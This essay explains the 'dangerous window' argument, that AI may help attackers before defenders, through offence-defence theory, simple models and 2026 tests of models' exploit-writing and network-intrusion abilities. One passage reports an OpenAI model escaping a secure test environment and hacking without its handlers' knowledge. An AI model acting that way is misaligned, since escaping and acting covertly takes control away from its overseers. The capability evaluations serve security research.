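# The dangerous window argument: when AI helps attackers before it helps defenders

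## What the argument claims and where it came from

Proponents of the dangerous window argument hold that advances in artificial intelligence may make certain kinds of serious harm easier to cause before defenders are able to prevent them, even if the same advances leave everyone safer in the end. The dangerous window is the period in which attackers can use an AI capability but adequate defences against it are not yet in place. The argument comes up mostly in discussions of attacks on software and of biological weapons. In 2026, two of the companies that build the most capable models made versions of it.

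Laid out in steps, it runs like this:

1. AI makes some attacks easier. A task that used to need a rare expert comes within reach of less skilled people, or the expert can now do it many times over.
2. The ability spreads. The first model that can do the task usually sits with one company, behind controls. Later, other companies build models as good, somebody publishes one for anyone to download, and the cost of running it falls. Some people who want to do harm get hold of it.
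3. Defence needs more time. Even where the same AI helps defenders, somebody has to write the repair, test it and install it on a great many machines, or manufacture a vaccine and deliver it.
4. If the ability reaches attackers before those defences are ready, an interval of raised risk follows.
5. Defence may then catch up, perhaps to a point where attacks are harder than they were at the start. Nothing in the first four steps guarantees this.

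The argument therefore depends on how long attackers take to get the capability and how long defenders take to prepare for it. Even a model that was very good at breaking into computers would open no window if repairs reached every machine before anyone hostile could use the model. The argument also assumes, without saying so, that somebody will try. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner states this assumption explicitly, saying that there are enough people with bad intentions that one should assume attempts, and that a single success could be catastrophic. She accepts both points, but not the policy of long-term restriction that others derive from them.

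### Some terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models existing at a given time. A model loses that label when newer models surpass it, but it remains as useful to an attacker as it was before. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can download, run and alter without the developer's permission. A developer can refuse to serve someone a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot stop people from using copies they have downloaded.

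Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI model than without it. It depends on the person as well as the model. An experienced chef giving advice over the phone would greatly improve a nervous home cook's dinner but would hardly change another professional's.

A patch is a repair that a software maker sends out, such as the update a phone offers to install overnight. An exploit is a working method of using a flaw to do something the program's owner would not allow. A zero-day is a flaw that an attacker may have found but that is unknown to those who could fix it. An n-day is a flaw that is publicly known or already fixed by the maker, but that remains open on machines without the update. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, consider n-days more dangerous than zero-days in some ways, because the patch itself shows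 an attacker where to look.

### The argument in 2026

That assessment is also the clearest recent statement of the argument. Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published it on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced the frontier model Claude Mythos Preview. In their tests, the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. They expect that powerful language models will in time help defenders more than attackers. Their precedent is the fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program random input until something crashes. People worried that fuzzers would help attackers find flaws faster. Fuzzers did help attackers in this way, but they are now a routine part of defending important software.

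But they expect this only "eventually". They write that attackers could gain the advantage in the short term if the leading developers are careless about how they release such models, and that the transition "may be tumultuous regardless". Only the first prediction depends on what a handful of companies do. Anthropic acted on it by withholding Mythos Preview from general release and giving it to selected companies and open-source developers.

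OpenAI made a similar case four months later, when it widened a programme that gives approved defenders access to its models for security work. Its announcement, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), warns that attackers will increasingly use AI at great speed and scale, and that defenders have a "narrowing window to prepare". OpenAI uses "window" in a different sense, to mean the time left before these tools are common among attackers. This is roughly what Toner calls an adaptation buffer, a period in which people know what is coming but it is not yet widespread. The dangerous window opens if that time runs out before defenders have finished preparing.

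These statements show what well-informed developers believe, or want customers and governments to believe, but they do not establish that a window exists. Both companies build the models that create the danger, and both were announcing programmes that offer their models as part of the remedy. Still, people outside the companies have reached similar conclusions. A year before OpenAI's announcement, *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued that defenders could gain more from AI than attackers, provided that AI does their work reliably and they keep pace with newly discovered flaws. CSET called that outcome "far from guaranteed". The subtitle of the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* (2026) nearly summarises the whole argument: short-term offensive opportunities, long-term defensive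 advantage.

### Offence and defence in the study of war

The idea that technology can favour attackers or defenders is much older than AI. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Jervis (1978) asked when a state can make itself safer without making its neighbours less safe, and argued that the answer depends largely on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Attackers have the advantage, in his sense, when it is easier to destroy the other army and take its territory than to defend one's own. To test this, he asked whether a state has to spend more or less than one dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. He also asked whether it is better to strike first or to wait, given the forces a state already has. The dollar test carries over most easily to AI.

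Later scholars tried to make the offence-defence balance measurable. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, defined it as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Here, the term means the cost of attacking successfully compared with the cost of preventing or absorbing the attack.

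In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, Van Evera (1998) remarked that conquering is almost never easier than defending, so he used "offense dominant" to mean only that attack is easier than usual. The dangerous window argument depends only on this weaker sense. People can suffer badly even while defence remains easier than attack, if attack has become easier than it was and defenders have planned for the old level of difficulty.

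The history of war also gives some reason to be cautious about judging whether attackers or defenders have the advantage while the balance is changing. As Jervis recounts, statesmen before 1914 expected, from Bismarck's quick, easy victories, that the next war would reward whoever moved first. Instead, trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Between the wars, Britain and France expected defence to keep dominating, while Germany invested money and attention in overcoming it. The prewar statesmen, and later Britain and France, based their expectations on the most recent evidence available. Anyone who judges the balance in software from a single year's models could make the same mistake.

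Writers who applied this thinking to AI did not start by assuming that it favours attackers. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Attack/Defense Balance*, the security technologist Schneier (2018) wrote that attackers on the Internet had long had the advantage and that AI might end it. He called AI the most promising technology he had seen for bringing defence level with attack, but he also expected it to create imbalances that nobody could foresee. CNAS's *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a survey of threats, analysed the long-term balance between attackers and defenders but left open where it would settle.

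The idea that attackers benefit first and defenders later came from Garfinkel and Dafoe's 2019 paper, *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*. Using simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, they found that growth in investment favours offence when investment is low and defence when it is high. They called this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. They explained the intuition for software in *War on the Rocks* that December. When both sides can find more flaws, the attacker at first finds more that the defender has missed, but in the long run the defender finds them all. This is the closest the earlier literature comes to a dangerous window, but it describes what changes as effort increases. To forecast what happens over time, one must also assume that AI keeps increasing effort until it passes the turning point.

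Jervis had in mind two states with armies and budgets, so his idea had to be adjusted for AI misuse, where the attacker could be almost anyone and the defender is everybody who runs software or can catch a disease. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, therefore treat society as a whole as the defender. They consider AI neutral between attack and defence, but suggest that attack often has a head start because exploiting an existing weakness takes less planning and coordination than building a comprehensive defence. They add that the same system can favour attackers in one field and defenders in another, so the answer for software may not hold for biology.

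### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The other precursor is a philosophical paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Real nuclear bombs need fissile material that is very hard to make. Had they been this easy to make, he argues, neither secrecy nor a ban would have held for long, and some small fraction of people would have used the method whatever the penalty.

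His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough out of what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing illegal things, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely enough that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. The threshold for "devastation" is the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

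Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question and does not try to prove it, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Some readers have taken him to recommend universal surveillance outright. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critical reply to the paper, objects that Bostrom claims only that such surveillance would be necessary if a biological technology existed that could kill billions in a single malicious use.

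Bostrom's less famous passages on how vulnerabilities open and close are the most useful for the dangerous window argument. A vulnerability opens when somebody discovers an easy method of destruction, and it closes when protection becomes reasonably affordable or the method stops being feasible. He recommends slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, so that protection arrives first or, failing that, so that the gap is as short as possible and other measures, or luck, can cover it. The dangerous window argument applies this reasoning to AI with a much lower threshold for harm. A year of crippling attacks on hospitals would count as a dangerous window, though it would fall far below Bostrom's threshold.

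### Claims it resembles

Some people hold that attackers will have a permanent advantage. Bostrom allows that the world could stay vulnerable for good if no protective technology is possible and the dangerous method remains feasible. If the attackers' advantage is temporary, a delay of a few months can be very valuable, provided defenders use it, because the danger they avoid in those months may never return. If the advantage is permanent, delay only postpones the harm, and protective measures have to last as long as the danger does. A rise in successful attacks would not by itself show which kind of advantage attackers have, because both look the same early on. Evidence that could distinguish them would come later, once the capability is in wide circulation and the defences are in place.

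The argument is also distinct from the worry that AI systems will themselves turn on people. Toner separates the two for a good reason: societies have long experience of adapting to powerful tools in bad hands, but none of dealing with machines more capable than people. The two are harder to separate now than when she wrote. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's article opens with an OpenAI model that escaped a supposedly secure test environment and carried out a hack without its handlers' knowledge. The remedies for the two problems only partly overlap. Patching a server protects it from both criminals and misbehaving models, but keeping a model away from criminals does not stop it from misbehaving inside its developer's own systems.

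People can accept the argument without thinking AI is harmful on balance. A new motorway can be well worth building and still be dangerous if it opens before its crash barriers are up. Carlini and colleagues expect models like the one they tested to bring more secure software and many other benefits, but they still warn about the transition.

### Why software and biology

Most potential misuses of AI do not fit every step of the argument. Deepfakes are easy to make and spread quickly, but a single one seems unlikely to cause the mass casualties that Toner has in mind. Nuclear weapons are destructive enough, but building one takes enriched uranium, which AI advice cannot supply. Toner's two examples are hacking critical infrastructure and making biological weapons, because in both cases a small group with the right knowledge could do harm far out of proportion to its size. How much of the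 obstacle in biology is knowledge, and how much is practical laboratory work, is an empirical question.

Bostrom's account also suggests why software and biology belong side by side. The more destructive a single act is, he observes, the less easy it has to be before it threatens civilisation. If five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could spend that year producing an agent that kills billions from a single release, civilisation would probably not last long. The same trade-off applies on a smaller scale to software, where many attacks are possible but most do limited harm, and to biology, where one successful attack might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

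Cyberattacks and biological attacks also differ in how defence works. Defenders can send a software fix over the same network that carries the attack, and researchers can test AI models against real programs and count the results. Vaccines, protective equipment and disease monitoring have to be physically present where they are needed, and nobody can ethically test a biological attack from start to finish. As a result, there is plenty of evidence about software, though it quickly goes out of date. Evidence about biology is indirect, so a dangerous window could open there without anyone having measured it.

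## A simple model of the window

Whether a dangerous window opens depends on when things happen, so three dates are enough for a simple model of it:

- t0, when a frontier model first shows the dangerous capability
- tA, when attackers can use that capability
- tD, when adequate defences against it are in place

The preparation time is tA − t0. The window is tD − tA, or zero if the defences come first.

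In an invented example, attackers get a capability 6 months after it first appears, and defenders need 18 months from the same starting point to prepare. The window lasts 12 months. If developers delay the spread by 3 months, attackers get the capability in month 9, and the window shrinks to 9 months. If defenders instead halve the time they need, they finish in month 9, and the window shrinks to 3 months. Doing both would close it. In this model, delaying attackers by a month shortens the window as much as preparing defenders a month sooner, so the choice between them depends on how hard each is to achieve.

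The example assumes that defenders start work at t0, and many will not. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes companies that spend little on security until an attack on them succeeds, and only then spend much more. If all the defenders in the example waited until attackers had the capability, they would finish 18 months after tA, however late tA came. Delaying the spread would then postpone the window without shortening it.

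Defenders can also start before t0 if they see a capability coming. In the example, starting 6 months early would cut the window from 12 months to 6. This is why Toner recommends better forecasting of specific capabilities, along with a limited delay in their spread, to lengthen the adaptation buffer.

The date tA refers to a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a beginner break into a power grid. Toner emphasises that the cost of reproducing a fixed level drops quickly once somebody has reached it, even as the cost of building the best model keeps rising. Attackers may therefore get the capability without getting a frontier model. Corsi and colleagues point to developments that can bring the date forward, such as methods for compressing a large model's abilities into a small one that runs on modest hardware. The preparation time can even be zero, because, as Toner warns,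 somebody may find a technique that suddenly makes models already in wide circulation much better at hacking.

Both tA and tD vary, because attackers and defenders are not uniform groups. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) divides attackers into states, criminals, terrorists, political activists, thrill seekers and insiders. A state that stole a frontier model could use the model's capabilities almost at t0, while a thrill seeker might have to wait until a model with the same capabilities is free to download. Defenders also differ, so the window may have closed for a large bank while it is still open for the bank's suppliers.

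"Adequate" also needs a standard. Lohn notes that people use "offence-defence balance" to mean several things, including what each side spends, how much damage attacks do and how much inconvenience defenders put up with. He doubts that a single definition is feasible or even desirable. A hospital that disconnected all its computers would be very hard to hack, but few people would call it well defended. The simplest standard is that defences are adequate once the risk returns to its level before t0.

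### Why a short window can be worse than a long one

If every attempt on an exposed target succeeds, the expected harm in any month is roughly the number of attempted attacks multiplied by the share of targets still exposed and by the damage from each success. Suppose attackers make 10 attempts a month, half of the targets are exposed and each success costs $1 million. A 12-month window then costs $60 million. A window of only 3 months, with 100 attempts a month and 80 per cent of targets exposed, costs $240 million, four times as much.

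These quantities also change during the window. In a 2001 essay on whether to publish software flaws, Schneier suggested graphing danger against time and minimizing the area under the curve. He added that the danger never falls to zero, because many computers are missing patches. Defenders can shrink this area without finishing any sooner. If they protect targets at a steady rate over 12 months, half of the targets are exposed on average. If they protect 80 per cent in the first month and the rest at the end of the 12 months, the average falls to about 23 per cent.

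AI could affect the number of attempted attacks as well as their chance of success. Murphy and Stone argue that a shortage of skilled labour has limited cyberattacks so far, since there are far more vulnerable companies than people trained to attack them. Criminals have also tended to ignore targets that would cost more to attack than they would yield. If AI does much of the skilled work, attackers can turn to companies that had been safe mainly because nobody bothered to attack them.

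The number of attackers may also grow while a flaw remains unpatched. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models this growth by assuming that existing attackers draw in new ones and that each attacks at a constant rate. A longer window therefore brings disproportionately more attacks. If the number of attackers doubled every 3 months, a 12-month window would have 15 times as many attacks as a 3-month window, although it is only 4 times as long. The paper also includes a version in which attackers eventually lose interest, which would make the later months less dangerous.

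Good defences can reduce the number of attempted attacks. According to *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), a workable attack may not be worth pursuing if the defender will probably find the flaw first, or repair it soon after the break-in.

A tenfold rise in attempts also doesn't have to mean ten times as many break-ins. If a target has three independent layers of defence and each stops nine attempts in ten, one attempt in a thousand gets through. A fourth such layer cuts this to one in ten thousand, which cancels out the tenfold rise. The attackers' speed could matter more than their numbers. In the model from *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025), a small change in how fast defenders detect intruders, relative to how fast intruders get past the defences, has the same effect as an exponential change in the number of attacks. Defenders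 can slow intruders down by requiring human approval for risky actions or by limiting how quickly data can move.

Nobody can draw Schneier's graph precisely. As *Windows of Vulnerability* explains, most organisations do not want to report break-ins, and the cause is very hard to establish once an intruder has fully taken over a system. Expected harm is therefore more useful for comparing policies than for predicting how much damage a window will cause.

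### How more effort can help attackers first

The three-date model takes tD as given, so it does not explain why defence should catch up at all if attackers keep improving too. The best-known answer comes from a model of what happens when both sides work harder.

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the offence-defence balance can depend on how much both sides are already spending. People often state the balance as a fixed ratio, so that if an attacker needs $3 million to overcome $1 million of defence, $6 million should overcome $2 million. But if a country is building a wall along its border, an attacker can go round half a wall, so a complete wall is much more than twice as useful.

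They apply the same reasoning to zero-days. In their model, a system has N flaws. The attacker and the defender each search it for some period, and the number of flaws each finds rises in proportion to its effort until there are none left. The attacker gets a zero-day whenever it finds a flaw that the defender has missed. If the attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds D, the expected number of zero-days is:

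A × (N − D) / N

Suppose there are ten flaws. If each side finds one, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero-days, because the defender has probably found a different flaw. If each side finds five, the attacker can expect 2.5. If each finds nine, the number falls back to 0.9, and if each finds all ten, it is zero. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this rise and fall offensive-then-defensive scaling.

As the defender finds more of the ten flaws, the attacker also has to find more to expect one zero-day. The number rises from two when the defender finds five to all ten when the defender finds nine.

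An attacker may need only one zero-day, so the chance of getting at least one is also worth calculating. Suppose that each side independently finds any given flaw with probability p. The chance that the attacker finds it and the defender misses it is p(1 − p). The chance that the attacker gets at least one zero-day from N flaws is then:

1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^N

For ten flaws, the chance of at least one zero-day is 61 per cent when p is 0.1, 94 per cent at 0.5, 61 per cent again at 0.9 and 9 per cent at 0.99. The formula is a variant of the model in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, which gives the expected number of zero-days rather than this chance. Both models give the same expected number, Np(1 − p), when both sides make equal effort.

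Garfinkel and Dafoe treat better search tools as equivalent to more effort, so we can model AI as raising p for both sides. If p starts at 0.1 and rises, the risk to defenders stays above its original level until p reaches 0.9, even though they find many more flaws. By the standard above, tD arrives at that point.

The last flaws may also take the most work to find. If the search is purely random, so that an hour's work has the same chance of finding each remaining flaw, finding 99 per cent of the flaws takes more than six times as much work as finding half of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that diminishing returns of this kind delay the point at which defence benefits but do not remove the basic pattern.

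The attacker's chances depend heavily on the number of flaws. With a thousand flaws and p at 0.99, the attacker can expect about ten zero-days and is almost certain to get at least one. Both sides would have to find 99.99 per cent of the flaws before that chance fell below 10 per cent. But some attacks need several flaws at once. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on an Iranian nuclear facility, used four zero-days in Windows. With ten flaws and p at 0.5, an attacker would have a 94 per cent chance of getting at least one zero-day but only a 22 per cent chance of getting four.

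### What happens when the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that both sides search independently and equally well, that defenders immediately fix every flaw they find, and that nobody adds new flaws. Each of these assumptions is doubtful. The table shows the attacker's chance of having at least one zero-day in a system with ten flaws, under the original assumptions and in three hypothetical cases that depart from them.

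| | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 61% | 94% | 61% | 9% |
| Overlap halves the attacker's chance of being alone in finding any given flaw | 37% | 74% | 37% | 5% |
| Defenders repair only 90% of the flaws they find | 61% | 96% | 85% | 68% |
| Defenders stay at p = 0.1 while attackers improve | 61% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

**Independent searching.** Overlap helps defenders because they can fix the flaws that both sides find. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that attackers and defenders using highly optimised tools may find more of the same flaws than people searching in their own ways. They therefore call the short-term effect of automation ambiguous, even though their basic model favours attackers at first. If searches were independent before AI and overlapped afterwards as in the table, the risk would return to its original 61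 per cent when p reached about 0.76, and the window would be shorter.

Evidence about human searchers suggests that attackers and defenders seldom find the same flaws. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, Rescorla claimed that attackers are unlikely to have rediscovered a flaw that a defender finds. If so, defenders gain little by finding it. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this consistent with their model when both sides find few flaws, and note that a later RAND study of zero-days supported the claim but did not settle it. Discoveries may also depend on one another, as when one flaw leads a researcher to several more. Ozment, who compiled eight years of flaws in the OpenBSD operating system, warned that models of flaw discovery often assume that discoveries are independent without checking.

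How much AI increases the overlap probably depends on who uses which tools. Two people running the same model on the same program may well find the same flaws. But an attacker with an open-weight model could modify it to search differently, or use it on old software that no defender is examining.

**A fixed stock of flaws.** Real programs keep changing, so defenders cannot search one once and be finished. Murphy and Stone point out that new features, suppliers' updates and even security fixes can introduce new flaws. If a program gains 10 flaws a month and each is repaired after 6 months, about 60 are open at any time, or about 30 if the repair time is halved.

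Defence wins in the long run only if defenders find most of the flaws, and find them faster than programmers add new ones. Lohn expects AI to produce more software, and more complex software, for defenders to look after, but also thinks it may help them design systems with fewer weaknesses. The window never closes if the number of open flaws settles at a higher level than before AI. If the number settles lower, the window closes, though some danger remains.

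The optimistic half of the model depends heavily on the assumption that defenders instantly repair every flaw they find. In the table, defenders who repair nine out of ten of the flaws they find never get back to the original level of risk. Even if both sides found all ten flaws, the attacker would still have a 65 per cent chance of a zero-day, or strictly speaking of a flaw that the defender knows about and has left open. Better searching could not reduce that risk, because there would be nothing more to find. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* uses a more elaborate model and similarly concludes that finding flaws and patching them are separate bottlenecks, and that defensive AI has to improve both enough to stay ahead of the growth in attackers.

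An attacker needs a flaw that works on some target, while a defender needs a change that is safe to install. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) notes that defenders must keep systems running and compatible with one another while attackers adapt in real time. Counts of the "bugs" a model has found can hide the difference between what attackers and defenders need. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) separates a candidate report, which is only a possible flaw that a model has flagged, from a flaw that the software's maintainers have confirmed and from a fix they have accepted.

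Some people who find flaws do not want them fixed. A state may prefer to keep a flaw secret so it can use it to attack others, which also leaves its own citizens exposed. *Would a ‘Cyber Warrior’ Protect Us?* models two states and finds that an arrangement in which both concentrate on defence is unstable under a range of assumptions about how likely others are to rediscover the same flaw.

The formula also leaves out which side finds a flaw first. If both sides find it, the formula counts it as safe, even if the attacker found it first and used it for months. Garfinkel and Dafoe acknowledge that their model covers only one round of conflict. They suspect that adding rounds would not usually change the pattern, but say they have not explored this in depth.

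*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* treats the search for a flaw as a race between attackers and defenders. Each side finds the flaw after a random time, so the attacker's chance of finding it first is the attacker's discovery rate divided by the sum of both rates. If defenders search three times as fast as attackers, attackers find the flaw first a quarter of the time. That share stays the same if AI makes both sides ten times faster, so speeding up both sides equally does not by itself favour defence. The model treats recovery as a separate ability that limits how long a compromise lasts but does not prevent it.

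**Equal effort.** Murphy and Stone object most strongly to this assumption. They accept that large technology companies are in something like the contest Garfinkel and Dafoe describe, but argue that many other companies neither recognise the risk nor are able to respond in time. They cite British government figures showing that only 40 per cent of businesses had adopted two-factor authentication and 19 per cent had given staff any cybersecurity training in the previous year. As the table's last row shows, the curve has no second half for a company that never improves. Its window stays open until it starts to invest, which may be after a serious attack.

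Equal spending does not guarantee equal results either. *The Adversarial Discount* is named for the way each dollar of defensive AI achieves less as the attacker's AI adapts to it. The paper also argues, outside its formal model, that companies will spend too much on outdoing one another's defences, so that attackers choose somebody else, and too little on pooling the warning signs each one sees.

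But unequal effort can also favour defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe count everyone with an interest in fixing a system as a single defender, and a report from any of them can lead to a patch for all the system's users. If defenders reached p = 0.9 while attackers were still at 0.1, the attacker's chance of a zero-day would be only about 10 per cent. Defenders could then avoid the dangerous middle of the curve, provided they patched the flaws before attackers caught up.

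### When defence may never catch up

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's account, defence wins only if defenders can cover every route of attack once they make enough effort. Software might meet this condition, since a given program has a limited number of flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence does. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, each interceptor has a 90 per cent chance of destroying its target, and every missile that gets through hits the ship. Ten missiles produce one hit on average and a hundred produce ten, so more spending on both sides helps only the attacker. The ship could in theory surround itself with a wall of interceptors, but they would probably get in one another's way.

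Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for later work. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) suggests that a lead in AI may not help defenders much in biology, because even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody developed with a weaker model. The paper adds that a lead may disappear in any field where performance approaches a ceiling. Whether defenders can cope then depends on whether the capability favours attack or defence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study which suggests that biosecurity currently favours offence and that AI may increase that advantage.

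If that is right, tD might never arrive for some biological threats, no matter how long defenders had to prepare. Defenders could still reduce the expected harm while the window stayed open by making attempts rarer or limiting the damage from each successful attack.

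## How far AI has lowered the barrier to attacking software

The models above describe an attack mainly as a search for flaws, but attackers also have to turn a flaw into a working exploit, find machines with that flaw, break in, move from the first machine to more valuable ones, and steal or damage something. Until recently, people did most of this by hand, and few were good at all of it.

### What used to limit attackers

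Irregular's *Offense at Scale* calls the shortage of skilled attackers that Murphy and Stone describe "attacker scarcity". Irregular, a security company that tests what AI models can do for attackers, argues that many organisations have planned their defences around this scarcity.

Expertise was scarce because learning to write exploits for modern software takes years. Time was scarce because an expert could work on only one network at a time and had to repeat much of the work for each new target. Suppose a break-in at a small company takes $5,000 of expert labour, and one victim in ten pays a ransom of $20,000. The average return is $2,000, so the attacker loses money and looks for richer targets. If AI cuts the labour cost to $500, the same company becomes worth attacking, even though its defences have not changed.

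AI can lower the barrier without running a whole attack. Irregular criticises early safety tests for focusing on whether a model could complete a break-in unaided, because a model that speeds up only the hardest steps already changes the economics of attacking. If an attack takes 40 hours, 30 of them spent writing the exploit, a model that writes it in one hour cuts the total to 11. The attacker can then attempt three to four times as many attacks in the same time, even while doing every other step by hand.

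AI helps attackers less with some other obstacles. They still need a way to turn stolen access into money or intelligence and still risk arrest, and some targets have people watching their networks around the clock.

### Tests of exploit writing

A test on the Firefox browser provides the most striking evidence that models can now do the expert's part. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had found flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the component that runs the code in web pages, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed all of them in the next version. Anthropic then had Opus 4.6 try to turn these flaws into working exploits for the old version, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced working exploits 181 times and gained partial control another 29 times. A month earlier, Anthropic had described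 Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

Both models started from known flaws, so the test covers only the middle of an attack. But according to Irregular, this is one of the steps where attackers have usually had to wait for a specialist. Controlling the JavaScript engine also does not give an attacker control of the computer, because browsers confine the code that web pages run. In a separate case, Mythos Preview combined four flaws to escape that confinement.

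Anthropic also tests its models on about a thousand open-source projects, where they have to find the flaws themselves. Each model gets one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program takes in data. Anthropic grades the worst crash the model can cause from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 and a smaller model, Sonnet 4.6, each caused a few hundred crashes at the bottom two tiers and one at tier 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the bottom two tiers, a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and ten at tier 5.

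Complete control was still rare, occurring in ten of 7,000 runs, or one in 700. But an attacker who can make thousands of runs does not need a high success rate, and all ten programs were fully patched.

Carlini and colleagues spent under $20,000 on about a thousand runs of an AI model against OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. They found a 27-year-old flaw that would let somebody crash machines remotely, along with several dozen other problems. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but as they point out, nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be. The realistic price is therefore that of the whole search, which an organised criminal group could still easily afford.

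There is less evidence on how much the model helps non-experts. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight and found a complete, working exploit in the morning. That would be a great deal of help, but these engineers worked for the company that built the model and had its tools and colleagues at hand, so their experience is weak evidence of how much the model would help outsiders.

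The model also failed at some tasks. For instance, it found a flaw in a program that keeps cloud customers' systems apart from one another, but could not turn it into a working exploit. Over 99 per cent of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, so Carlini and colleagues could describe very few of them, and outsiders had little to check. The researchers did hire security contractors to review 198 of the model's reports, and the contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in 89 per cent of them.

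Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to attack software. Carlini and colleagues attribute its ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision. If they are right, any developer that builds a model that is much better at programming may also, without intending to, build one that is much better at attacking software.

Researchers outside Anthropic soon built harder tests. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. One test, ExploitBench, by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 flaws, all since fixed, in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The model is given the flawed version and the patch, and a program checks how far it gets towards a full exploit. Mythos Preview produced full exploits, which can run any code inside the engine, for 21 of the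 41 flaws. No other model produced one under the same conditions, though one did so for two flaws with its own special set-up. Anthropic ran the test on its own models, but Lee and Brumley verified the records.

ExploitGym, from a group of universities and research institutes, is broader. It covers 898 patched flaws in widely used software, and models get two hours to exploit each one. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases, about 17 per cent, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. The testers had switched off some of the software's protections, so the model would probably do worse against a normal installation. Like Mythos Preview, one other model could frequently write exploits for the core of the Linux operating system.

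Cheng and colleagues also tested models on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. They let each model attack simulated copies of 12 contracts that real attackers had recently exploited, with up to eight tries per contract. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took a simulated $35 million, $15 million more than the next best model. The result shows that the model can match successful human attackers, but not that it can exploit contracts they could not.

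### A simulated company network

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* comes closer to testing a whole attack. The institute, a British government body that evaluates frontier models, built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. An attacker must complete 32 steps, from first looking around to controlling the entire network. The institute estimates that all 32 would take a person 20 hours.

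In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16 and never finished. Two years earlier, the best models could barely do beginners' exercises. Mythos Preview also solved 73 per cent of the institute's expert-level puzzles, which each test a single skill. No model could solve any of these puzzles before April 2025.

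Ten attempts are too few to give a precise success rate. If the attempts are independent, 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The rate also depends on how much computing the tester allows. The institute allowed 100 million tokens (fragments of text that a model reads or writes) per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it neared that limit.

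A model that succeeds 30 per cent of the time has an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, but a real company might not allow it that many. The simulated network had no security staff looking for intruders and none of the defensive software that many companies use, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. The testers also gave it access to the network at the start and told it to attack. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once somebody had given it access. It could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

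The model failed in another simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents a system that controls industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers it had to pass through first, so its failure is no evidence about whether it could attack the industrial equipment itself.

The institute said it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to intruders, because the best models would soon do too well on undefended ranges to be told apart. Against a weak network, later models can do at least as well as its April results show.

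### Attacks on real organisations

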